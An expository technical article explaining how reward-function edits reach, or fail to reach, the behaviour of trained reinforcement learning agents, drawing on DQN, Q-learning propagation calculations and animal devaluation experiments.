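# Reward-function edits and gradual behaviour change in model-free reinforcement learning agents

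## What an edit to the reward function does and does not touch

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer chooses a reward function, a rule that assigns these rewards based on what happens in the agent's surroundings, and training adjusts the agent to make their total as large as possible. Designers sometimes change the reward function after an agent has already learned, for example to correct a mistake or give the agent a different task. How this affects the agent's behaviour depends on the form in which it stored what it learned, and in one large class of agents the change has no immediate effect.

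Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen, with the change in game score as the reward. In one of these games, Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose an engineer takes such a network once it plays Breakout well and reverses the sign of the reward. Knocking out a brick now gives a negative reward, so the best strategy is to leave the wall standing. If the engineer has frozen the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), it keeps knocking out bricks exactly as before, however long it runs. If training continues, the network still knocks out bricks at first, and its play shifts only as successive updates change the weights.

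### The vocabulary

At each time step the agent is in some *state*, which for an Atari agent means the recent screens, and it takes an *action*, such as moving the paddle left. The game then moves to a new state, and the reward function issues a *reward*, a single number for that step. Points often arrive long after the move that earned them (thousands of steps later in some games, as Mnih and colleagues note), so training that looked only at the next reward would get nowhere. It aims instead at the *return*, the sum of rewards from the present step $t$ to the end of the game at step $T$, with later rewards counting for less:

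$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value when $\gamma$ is 0.99, while a reward only ten steps away keeps about 0.1% when $\gamma$ is 0.5.

A *policy* maps each state to the probabilities of actions, so it fully specifies how the agent behaves. A *value function* is the agent's stored estimate of the return it can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. Some agents store action values, usually written $Q(s,a)$, and derive a policy from them by taking the action with the highest value in each state. Others use policy gradient methods, which train a network to output the policy directly (Jensen, 2023, *An introduction to reinforcement learning for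 neuroscience*).

An agent that always took the action with the highest stored value could easily miss better ones it had never tried. To find them, the agent needs *exploration*, and the simplest kind is to act at random some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. Mnih and colleagues started with fully random play, lowered $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 over the first million frames, and kept it there for the rest of training.

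### Where the reward enters the program

Mnih and colleagues named their network a deep Q-network, or DQN. Stripped to a skeleton, with $\theta$ for the network's weights, its training loop runs like this:

```
1  with probability ε take a random action a;
   otherwise take the action a with the highest Q(s, a; θ)
2  observe the next state s' and the reward r
3  store (s, a, r, s') in memory
4  draw a batch of stored examples at random from memory
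5  for each example compute a target: y = r + γ · max Q(s', a'; θ)
   (or y = r if the game has ended)
6  adjust θ so that Q(s, a; θ) moves towards y
```

The training program applies the reward function when the reward arrives in line 2, and the resulting number affects the weights through the target in line 5. The line that picks the action uses the state and the weights but not the reward. The forward pass, which computes the network's output from its input, takes four recent frames shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and produces one number per available action. Those frames could carry some information about the reward, since an Atari game displays its score, but the engineer's minus sign is in the training program and doesn't change how the emulator draws the screen.

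Current software has the same division. Stable-Baselines3 is a library of reinforcement learning algorithms. In its *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn*, the training function reads rewards from memory and adds them to the discounted value of the next state. The function that selects actions takes an observation, some data for networks that carry information between steps, and a switch that turns exploration off, but it doesn't take a reward. *Deep Q-Network (DQN)*, a documentation page for another such library, skrl, describes separate procedures for decision making and learning. The decision-making procedure uses only the state, the stored values and the exploration rate.

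Freezing the agent removes lines 3 to 6. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) describes what remains as looking up an action without reflection. An engineer could delete the reward function and the frozen agent would play the same way. Mnih and colleagues made a milder change in the original experiments. During training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, but they evaluated the agents on the unmodified games, where scores keep their real size. This difference could not affect which actions the agents chose during evaluation, because the line that picks actions does not use the reward.

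For an agent that is still learning, the memory in lines 3 and 4 delays the effect of an edit. It stores each reward as a number computed when the agent earned it, and editing the function does not recompute those numbers. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this property to make recent experience weigh more heavily in the updates, by multiplying new rewards by a factor that grows slowly during training and leaving the old entries alone. After an edit that flips the reward's sign, the memory holds contradictory records of the same move in the same position, +1 from before the edit and −1 from after it, and the first batches drawn consist almost entirely of old records. By default, Stable-Baselines3 keeps the latest million steps and makes one update for every four steps of play, so if the memory is full when the edit comes, about 250,000 updates pass before the last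 obsolete reward drops out. An engineer can empty the memory or recompute its rewards under the new rule.

### Four routes from a new objective to new behaviour

DQN is a *model-free* agent. It learns from samples of play and, as Mnih and colleagues put it, never explicitly constructs an estimate of the game. A *model-based* agent has such an estimate, a model that predicts which state will follow an action and what reward will come with it. In the form Jensen describes, the agent chooses each action by simulating the consequences of different actions and picking the one with the highest total predicted reward. Because the agent uses the reward function, or at least a copy of it, to make this choice, the sign flip can in principle reverse its next move, even though the flip has no effect on a frozen DQN.

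Retraining and planning are two of four routes by which a new objective can reach behaviour:

- In retraining, the agent collects rewards under the new rule, and updates gradually rewrite its stored values or policy.
- In planning with an edited reward model, someone changes the reward part of the agent's model, and the agent works out its actions afresh from the altered predictions.
- When the objective is an input, the agent has learned to act on a description of the reward or goal, and the user supplies a different description.
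- In retargeting, someone alters the network's activations or weights directly, without training it on a new reward.

The effect of a reward-function edit on a planning agent depends on whether the edit reaches the agent's model. A planner that learned its reward predictions from experience will keep using the old ones if the engineer changes only the external rule, until new rewards have corrected them. Planning has an advantage when the engineer can edit the model itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda built around learning the reward function from human feedback, argues that a model-based agent adapts more quickly to changes in the reward model because it can update its value estimates without further interaction with the environment. Such an agent can also avoid an unacceptable outcome that has never occurred, provided the reward model is accurate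 about situations the agent has never visited, which is a demanding requirement.

Not every model-based agent plans at each move. Some learn a policy inside the model and then act from the stored policy, much as a DQN acts from stored values. *Language-Guided World Models* (2024) describes agents of this type and compares them with model-free agents when the environment's dynamics change but the rewards do not. The model-based agent needs new data only to update its model, and can then re-optimise all its policies on simulated experience, whereas a model-free agent with $m$ tasks has to collect fresh data for each of the $m$ policies. The same reasoning applies to an edited reward, since the model can be paired with any other reward function. But the agent still has to re-optimise its policy, and if the policy was frozen after training, editing the reward does not change it, just as it does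 not change a trained Atari network.

The input route leaves the reward function unchanged and instead trains the agent to handle different goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes conditioning the reward function on instructions in ordinary language, which would serve as human-readable task labels and let one agent pursue many goals in the same environment. A user who wants something different can then change the instruction. The architecture alone does not guarantee that the agent will respond sensibly to an instruction unlike those it met in training.

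### Three questions that get run together

A claim that an agent does or does not respond to a change of reward may be about whether its behaviour changes at all, how much new experience that takes, or whether the new behaviour is good. An agent can respond in one of these senses but not in another.

An agent's behaviour may stay the same after an edit because its weights are frozen, or because the edit did not change which policy is best. As Lee and colleagues point out, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. If the rewards were doubled, a learning agent would eventually double its stored values but still rank the actions in the same order. (In the original DQN even the stored values would stay the same, because the training program reduced every reward to 1, 0 or −1.) The agent may also never encounter the edit. If the new rule places a large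 bonus in a part of the game that the old policy avoids, a model-free agent gets no evidence of it until exploratory moves happen to lead there. By contrast, a skilled Breakout player would encounter the flipped sign constantly, because every brick it hits brings a penalty. An experimenter who observes no change has to rule out all of these explanations before drawing any conclusion about what the agent has learned to pursue, which is itself disputed.

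In a simulation by Jensen, an agent moves around a grid, earning 50 for reaching the goal, with a penalty of 100 for walking off a cliff and 1 for every other step. At episode 40, Jensen moved the goal and put a penalty of 5 at its old location. A planner adapted rapidly, as did an agent with a successor representation, which is a stored prediction of how often it will visit each state, kept separate from the rewards of those states. An agent that had learned only the values of states did not adapt rapidly. However, Jensen had written the new rewards into the first two agents, while the value learner had no separate store of rewards to update. The simulation therefore compares what agents can do once they have a new reward function, and leaves out the experience needed to discover it. The planner needed little experience to adapt, but in the same set of simulations it took far more computing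 time per episode than a model-free learner. For Atari games, *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified game environments, includes a simple way to rewrite the reward so that researchers can test how rapidly an agent adapts to a new objective.

An agent can adjust to new rewards quickly and still choose badly. In another of Jensen's simulations, an agent with a successor representation had learned to turn right at the start, towards a medium-sized reward in the upper right corner, with a smaller one in the upper left. Jensen then added a large reward in the bottom left corner and recomputed the agent's values under the new rewards, but the agent kept turning right. Its stored predictions were still based on its old policy, which was unlikely to reach the bottom left corner even after a left turn.

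Flipping the sign of the reward can cause the same problem. Suppose that turning left leads to a choice between collecting 10 points and collecting nothing, while turning right leads to 4 points that the agent cannot avoid. Without discounting, the trained agent stores a value of 10 for left and 4 for right, and goes left. Negating the network's outputs after the sign flips gives −10 for left and −4 for right, so the agent goes right and loses 4 points. The best move is still to go left and then collect nothing. The stored 10 was the return from the best play under the old reward, and the best play has changed. The correct new values cannot be calculated from the two values stored at the first turn, because neither reflects what collecting nothing after turning left would be worth.

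Whether behaviour is "good" also depends on which reward is used to judge it, and after an edit there are at least two, the old one and the new one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an accidental sign flip of this kind. The researchers were using reinforcement learning to adjust a language model, with a penalty for drifting too far from natural language, when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model learned to write natural language with the most negative sentiment possible. The training had worked according to the reward the program actually computed, but according to the reward the researchers had meant to write, the result was "maximally bad output". Because the faulty sign was in place while the model trained, the episode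 doesn't show how fast an already trained agent changes its behaviour after an edit.

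## Tests of changed outcomes in animals, 1930 to 2013

Psychologists argued about a version of this problem decades before reinforcement learning programs existed. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may have stored only a response to the lever. This fits Edward Thorndike's law of effect, in which the food strengthens a connection between a situation and an action, and that connection then produces the action. Alternatively, the rat may have stored what pressing brings, and press because it currently wants that food. Both accounts predict the same pressing as long as the food's value stays the same. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the outcome's value and see whether the behaviour changes before the animal can relearn it. This is called a *revaluation test*.

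### Learning a maze without food

In *Introduction and removal of reward, and maze performance in rats* (1930), Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik compared three groups of hungry rats. The first group found food at the end of a maze every day, the second never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards. Each rat made one run a day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure that uses the original data. The first group made steadily fewer errors, while the second went on making many. The third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12, and from then on these rats did as well as the first group.

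For the first ten days, a model-free learner in the group fed only from day 11 would have received only zero rewards, so it would have had no reason to prefer one turn to another. The food on day 11 would then have raised the stored value of the last step before the goal, but under the simplest learning rule the learner would have needed more runs to carry that value back towards the start. The rats' behaviour changed after only one rewarded run. Tolman proposed that they had already learned the layout of the maze, as a "cognitive map", before there was any food. He called this latent learning because it did not show in their behaviour until they were given food.

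However, the experiment doesn't rule out every learner that acts on stored values. A DQN stores its past moves, so after one rewarded run it could replay moves from the unrewarded days and raise the values of moves earlier in the maze without running it again. The rats had also reached the food by running the maze, which gave them one new reward to learn from. A stricter test would change the worth of an outcome without letting the animal obtain that outcome through the behaviour being tested.

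### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported a test of this kind. The method, called outcome devaluation, has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. The experimenter makes that food less attractive without any lever pressing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it the food and then something that makes it ill.
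3. The rat returns to the lever, and the experimenter records how often it presses while no food arrives.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, a study of drugs and habits in rats, describes one version of the procedure. On each of three days, the rats received 40 free deliveries of the food and then an injection of either lithium chloride, which causes nausea, or, in the comparison group, harmless saline. The next day they had ten minutes at the lever with no food. A day later, pressing earned food again for 15 minutes so that the experimenters could confirm that the aversion had formed.

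Experimenters must withhold the food in the third stage, a procedure psychologists call testing *in extinction*. If pressing still produced food the rat now dislikes, a rat that had stored only a response could learn from each mouthful to press less, and the experimenter could not tell this relearning from a decision based on what the rat expected. Pressing tends to decline in all the animals when no food comes, so the test compares rats that have an aversion to the food with rats that don't.

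In an experiment reported in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had received lithium chloride ate fewer sucrose pellets than rats that had received saline, but both groups pressed about equally often in the extinction test. When pressing produced pellets again, the lithium-treated rats pressed less. An experimenter who had run only the rewarded test could easily have concluded that the rats were choosing with the outcome in mind.

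In two experiments, Adams and Dickinson gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food for free. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated strictly within each session in the second. They then created an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. Because every rat had an aversion to one of the foods, general sickness could not explain a difference between the groups. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in extinction. Adams and Dickinson later let the rats work for food again and confirmed that the two aversions were comparably strong. So the rats had stored some connection between pressing and the particular food it produced, and an aversion to that food reduced pressing before pressing had led to any bad result.

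### What long training changes

In a follow-up paper in 1982, Adams examined when the effect occurs. According to the summary by Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, moderately trained rats press less for a devalued food, but extensively trained rats keep pressing, which is known as the overtraining effect. Psychologists call behaviour that responds to devaluation *goal-directed* and behaviour that does not *habitual*, though an observer watching the lever before the test might see no difference.

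The effect has exceptions. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. The last action before the reward, putting the head into the food tray (the "magazine"), also remains sensitive, although Daw and colleagues describe the evidence for this as less persuasive. In the experiment they show, the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats, some with brain lesions.

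Dickinson argued in 1985 that heavy training makes a rat's behaviour independent of its outcome only indirectly. A heavily trained rat no longer experiences much connection between how it presses and how much food it gets, and he thought this loss was the cause. In support, he reported that even limited training could produce insensitivity to devaluation if the reward schedule made the connection weak. One such schedule rewards the first press after an unpredictable delay, so a rat that presses quickly gets little more food than one that presses slowly. A 2017 rat study, *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, reports a form of learning that is insensitive to devaluation from the start, which also counts against treating habit simply as the late stage of practice.

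Researchers have struggled to reproduce the overtraining effect in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) and found one published demonstration, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. In that experiment, participants pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days were less likely to adjust their key presses than those who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues then reported five experiments of their own, including two independent attempts to repeat Tricomi's. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five.

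In one of the five experiments by de Wit and colleagues, 74 students learned to press a left or right foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the corresponding wrist. Some had six training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants that no more shocks would come there, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that wrist. The team aimed for at least 24 people per group in all five experiments, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting an effect roughly half the size of the one in the 2009 study. Four laboratories later ran a joint preregistered study and again found no statistical evidence that the amount of training had a main effect on habits.

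These failures don't show that people lack habits. Ninety-nine trials in one sitting is very little practice compared with a daily routine, and de Wit and colleagues suggest that the procedures may be insensitive to the length of training. But some of the evidence for habits is also open to doubt. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a revaluation test from de Wit's earlier work and found, using other tests, that people whose behaviour had looked habitual knew about the outcomes and could have been using that knowledge. A failure to adjust in a revaluation test is therefore weak evidence about what someone has stored, unless the experimenter has checked that the test gave them the information they needed to adjust. The human results cast doubt on the claim that practice reliably turns goal-directed actions into habits, but not on the finding that a rat's lever pressing can respond to devaluation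 in some conditions and not in others.

### Two ways to value an action

Daw, Niv and Dayan matched the two patterns in rats to the two kinds of reinforcement learning. In their theory the brain has a model-free system that stores, or "caches", one number for each action in each situation, and a model-based system that works out the value of an action by searching through its possible consequences. The search uses this rule:

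$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the learned probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. When a state ends the trial, its value is the reward there.

In their simplified lever task, pressing the lever delivers food to the tray, and entering the tray then earns a reward of 1. Entering without pressing first earns nothing. After enough training, both systems assign pressing a value close to 1. Suppose the food then becomes worthless, and the animal learns this by eating it away from the lever. The search system replaces the 1 at the end of the sequence with 0, works back through the same transitions, and gets a value of 0 for pressing. The cached value of pressing stays near 1 because it contains no record of which food it came from. It falls only when the animal presses and experiences the bad outcome.

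To explain which system controls behaviour at any moment, Daw and colleagues proposed that each system tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, and that the brain uses the less uncertain estimate for each action, even if the other estimate is higher. Early in training this favours search, because a single rewarded trial immediately changes its estimates for every action that leads to the reward. The cache learns more slowly, because the value of entering the tray has to rise before it can raise the value of pressing.

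The cache's estimates become more accurate with training, but search always loses some accuracy because a brain cannot follow every branch of a large tree of possibilities. The model represents this loss as noise that builds up with each step of the search. Looking up a stored number adds no such noise. In simulations of the simple task, the cache eventually gave the more certain estimate for pressing the lever, while search still gave the more certain estimate for entering the tray, which is one step closer to the food. When the task had two actions and two foods, the animal's experience was spread over more possibilities, and search still gave the more certain estimate even for the lever. The simulations thus reproduced both the overtraining effect and its exceptions.

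This agreement is weaker support for the model than it may seem, because Daw and colleagues built the model to explain these very results and sought a qualitative match rather than a quantitative fit. The model's eventual switch to the cache for the lever press also depends on its assumption about noise in the search. Lesion experiments provide more direct evidence for two separable systems. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive to devaluation despite overtraining. Damage to prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Daw and colleagues acknowledged that there was only limited evidence about where or how the brain might carry out the proposed comparison of uncertainties.

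The theory may help explain some of the failures in human studies. It predicts that search will control behaviour for longer when there are several actions with different outcomes, and De Wit's shock experiment used two pedals and two shocks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Tricomi's participants also worked for two kinds of snack.

The overtraining effect has no direct counterpart in a DQN, which has no way of searching through consequences however briefly it has trained.

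### A cue for salt

Devaluation by illness gives the animal a chance to learn that the food has become bad before it returns to the lever. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, removed that chance. They taught 12 rats that when a particular metal lever appeared together with a sound, a salty solution was about to enter their mouths through an implanted tube. The solution was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats reacted to it with disgust. Another lever came before a sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The solutions came regardless of what the rats did. After at least 50 pairings of cue and solution, the rats approached the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

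The researchers then gave the rats injections that produce the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the animals had never been in before. The next day, the salt lever appeared but no salt followed. The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change significantly, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Later in the session, the researchers gave them the salty solution again, and the rats showed mostly signs of pleasure. Several days after their salt levels had returned to normal, the salt lever had lost much of its attraction.

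Stored values alone do not predict this reversal. Every experience of the salt lever had been bad, so a model-free learner would have stored a negative value for it, and that value would rise only after the lever had been followed by salt that now tasted good. Adding bodily state as an input would not solve the problem, because the learner would never have experienced salt deficiency and so could not have learned a different value for it. The rats must have stored the fact that the lever predicted the taste of salt separately from how unpleasant that taste had been, so the predicted taste could take on a new value when their bodies changed.

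Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model in which the brain's present state modifies a learned value when the animal meets a cue. The model represents that state with a factor $\kappa$ and adds $\log\kappa$ to the learned reward. In the normal state $\kappa$ is 1, so $\log\kappa$ is 0 and the learned reward stays the same. If the learned reward were −2 and salt deficiency raised $\log\kappa$ to 4, the result would be +2, and the rat would approach. The formula predicts the direction of the change correctly, but it does not by itself explain why only the salt lever became attractive, because adding the same amount to every cue would also have made the third lever attractive. The change has to apply specifically to cues that predict salt, which requires the stored association between the lever and the taste.

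The experiment shows an immediate change in how rats approach a cue, which differs from choosing an action to get salt. In earlier experiments, which Robinson and Berridge discuss, salt-deprived rats failed to work for salt until they had tasted it in the deprived state. Psychologists call this need to experience an outcome's new value *incentive learning*. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from this apparent contradiction. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the results differ because the distinctive cue can become attractive in itself. They also mention earlier reports in which salt-deprived rats pressed more on a lever that had been paired with salt, so the boundary between the two sets of results is not entirely clear.

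The usual explanation of incentive learning is that the animal knows what outcome its action will bring but has not yet learned what that outcome is now worth. The animal would then resemble a planning agent whose designer has changed the external reward without changing the agent's own reward model. Daw and colleagues proposed instead that tasting the outcome makes the search system's estimate more certain, which allows that system to take control from the cache. Their explanation, unlike the usual one, predicts that an animal with a damaged caching system should adjust its actions without first tasting the outcome.

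## How stored values and action tendencies follow a new reward, 1988 to 1999

A cached value of the kind Daw and colleagues describe falls only through new experience, and how long this takes depends on its update rule. The delay can be calculated exactly for the standard reinforcement learning rules if the problem is small enough.

### The update rules

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed methods that correct a prediction by comparing it with the next one. In his example, a forecaster estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday at once, whereas a conventional method waits for Saturday's weather. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used the same idea in 1959, but the method remained poorly understood until Sutton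 proved that it converges in some special cases.

If the agent keeps a table with one entry per state, the simplest version of the rule is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the stored value of the current state, $r_t$ is the reward for the step the agent just took, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the stored value of the state it reached. The bracket contains the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The *learning rate* $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap each update closes.

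Christopher Watkins extended the idea to actions in his 1989 thesis and called the result Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, received $r$ and arrived in $s'$, and the maximum is over the actions available in $s'$. DQN trains its network towards the same target. When the values are stored in a table, each update changes only the entry for the state and action just experienced, so a changed reward further on affects earlier entries only through the stored value of the next state.

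Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the stored values converge to the correct ones if the agent keeps them in a table, the rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For each action in each state, the successive learning rates must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The theorem allows any starting values, so it also covers an agent whose designer edits the reward after training, since the old values can be treated as the starting values for a new problem. The theorem guarantees eventual convergence but does not specify how long it will take.

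### A corridor whose exit pays less

Suppose every episode starts at a fork. One branch is a one-way corridor that takes ten moves, including the one at the fork, and gives a reward of 4 at the exit. The other branch ends the episode after one move and gives a reward of 2. No other move gives a reward, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). A trained Q-learning agent stores a value of 4 for each of the ten corridor moves and 2 for the other branch, and always takes the corridor.

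An engineer now cuts the reward at the exit to 1. The best choice becomes the branch with a reward of 2, but the agent keeps walking the corridor until the corridor's stored value at the fork falls below 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first walk under the new rule lowers the value of the last move from 4 to 3.7. The other nine moves keep the value 4, because the agent updated each of them before reaching the exit, when the next move's value was still 4. On the second walk, the second-last move has a target of 3.7, so its value falls slightly. The correction therefore moves back by at most one move per walk, and each update closes only a tenth of the gap between a move's value and its target.

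Let $e_k(n)$ be the share of the original error of 3 that remains, after $n$ walks, in the value of the move $k$ steps from the exit. The last move has $k=1$ and the choice at the fork has $k=10$. The update rule gives

$$e_k(n) = (1-\alpha)\,e_k(n-1) + \alpha\,e_{k-1}(n-1)$$

with $e_k(0)=1$ for every move and $e_0(n)=0$, because the reward at the exit is already correct. The solution is a binomial probability:

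$$e_k(n) = \Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) < k\big] = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

The stored value is then $1 + 3\,e_k(n)$.

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game that explains why a binomial appears here. Each move the agent has made is recorded on a card, with the reward it brought and the state it led to. The newest card is on top of the deck, and the bottom card holds the starting values. To find the stored value of a move, a player searches down from the top for a card recording that move, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and continues from the next state, using only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for an older one. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting value. The player's average winnings equal the stored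 value. In the corridor, a player who starts at the fork flips one coin for each walk and moves one step closer to the exit with each head. A player who gets ten heads collects the new reward of 1, and a player who gets fewer collects the old value of 4 from the bottom card.

| Walks since the edit | Last move ($k=1$) | Fifth move from the exit ($k=5$) | Fork ($k=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
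| 11 | 1.94 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 56 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 3.85 |
| 110 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.99 |

The value of the last move falls below 2 after 11 walks. The value at the fork doesn't change for nine walks, and the tenth lowers it by less than a billionth. It is 2.02 after 109 walks and 1.99 after 110, so the agent first takes the other branch in episode 111. For most of those episodes, the agent has accurate values near the exit but still walks towards it, because it chooses at the fork, which the correction has not yet reached. Jensen shows the same pattern in a simulated gridworld, where the temporal-difference error starts at the reward and moves back along the path during training.

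The switch also stops the learning, because an agent that always picks the highest stored value never enters the corridor again. The value at the fork therefore stays at 1.99, nearly twice the true figure. If the engineer restored the payment of 4, this agent would still take 2 rather than return to the corridor. Even an exploratory visit would at first lower the value at the fork further, because the stored value one move into the corridor has already dropped to about 1.65.

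### Longer returns and larger steps

The ten-move relay is a consequence of looking only one step ahead. An agent can instead add up several rewards before it consults a stored value. The *$m$-step return* is

$$G_t^{(m)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{m-1} r_{t+m-1} + \gamma^m \max_{a} Q(s_{t+m},a)$$

and the agent moves $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards it. In the corridor, each head in the card game now covers $m$ moves, so the player at the fork needs only $10/m$ heads, rounded up.

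Sutton described a smoother alternative called TD($\lambda$). Whenever the latest prediction changes, the method also adjusts earlier predictions, multiplying the adjustment by $\lambda^i$ for a prediction $i$ steps back. It does this by keeping a fading record of recently visited states, called an *eligibility trace*. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is the one-step rule, and with $\lambda = 1$ it adjusts all earlier predictions equally. Under TD($\lambda$), heads in the card game moves the player a random number of steps, averaging $1/(1-\lambda)$ in a long enough corridor.

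| What the agent learns from | Walks before the fork falls below 2 |
|---|---|
| One-step target | 110 |
| Two-step return | 56 |
| Five-step return | 23 |
| Traces with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 22 |
| Complete return to the exit | 11 |

With complete returns the fork changes as fast as the last move does, and the length of the corridor no longer matters.

Sutton, by contrast, argued for learning from the stored value of the next state rather than from the complete outcome. He imagined a game position that a player knows is bad because it has led to a loss 90% of the time. A new position then leads to the bad one, but the game ends in a win. A learner that relies on the complete outcome marks the new position as winning because of one lucky game, while a temporal-difference learner correctly marks it as bad. This advantage depends on the stored value of the next state being roughly right. After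 a reward edit, the stored values of the states between the agent and the changed reward are wrong, and a method that learns from them keeps passing on the old reward until they are corrected. The case for short returns is therefore strong while the rewards stay fixed, but weaker just after an edit.

Longer returns have other drawbacks. They include the random variation in every reward along the way, and in Q-learning they may also include the effects of the agent's exploratory mistakes. If the agent chooses well and then makes a random mistake three steps later, a five-step return counts that mistake against the good choice. This problem does not arise in the corridor because there are no choices after the fork. Watkins and Dayan noted that their proof does not extend easily to updates that use rewards from more than one step.

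Raising the learning rate also shortens the delay. For one-step updates, the number of walks is roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. It is about 1,100 at 0.01, 110 at 0.1, 55 at 0.2 and 21 at 0.5. At 1, each update replaces the old value completely, but the number is still 10 because the correction can travel only one move per walk. When rewards are random, however, a large learning rate makes the stored value follow the latest sample instead of the average.

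Many programs therefore reduce the learning rate as they gain experience. Humphrys, a computer scientist, describes a scheme with a separate rate for each action in each state, high when the agent has few samples and low when it has many. In a well-visited part of the problem, one new sample then hardly changes the stored value. This suits a fixed reward and works badly after an edit. Suppose the stored value of the last corridor move is the plain average of all the payments the agent has received there, which amounts to a learning rate of one divided by the number of visits. After $N$ payments of 4 and $m$ payments of 1, the average is

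$$\frac{4N + m}{N + m}$$

and it falls below 2 only when $m$ exceeds $2N$. An agent that had walked the corridor 1,000 times before the edit would need 2,001 more walks to correct the last move alone, compared with 11 at a constant rate of 0.1. Yet this schedule satisfies the conditions of the convergence theorem, and the constant rate does not, because the squares of a constant rate add up to infinity. A guarantee of eventual accuracy tells an engineer nothing about how quickly the agent will respond to a correction.

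### When the neglected branch improves

All these calculations assume that the agent encounters the changed reward in every episode. That holds when the engineer lowers the reward on the path the agent already prefers. But if the corridor still gives 4 and the reward on the other branch rises from 2 to 6, a *greedy* agent, which always takes the action with the highest stored value, will choose the corridor forever. It never takes the other branch, so it never corrects its outdated value of 2 for that branch.

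Exploration is what breaks the deadlock. Under the rule that Jensen writes as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ has the highest value}]$$

the agent spreads its random choices evenly over the $|\mathcal{A}|$ available actions. The last term adds $1-\varepsilon$ for the action with the highest stored value and nothing for the others. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and two actions, the agent takes the neglected branch with probability 0.025, or once in 40 episodes on average. There is about an 8% chance that it fails to do so even once in the first 100.

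The agent also needs more than one visit. At a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value rises from 2 to 2.4 on the first visit and passes 4 on the seventh, after about 280 episodes on average. If the improved reward lay at the end of its own ten-move corridor, the agent would need 97 visits, or almost 3,900 episodes. The wait grows even faster when the route requires several unusual choices. If the agent has to make two such choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 40, it reaches the reward once in 1,600 episodes, and if it has to make three, once in 64,000.

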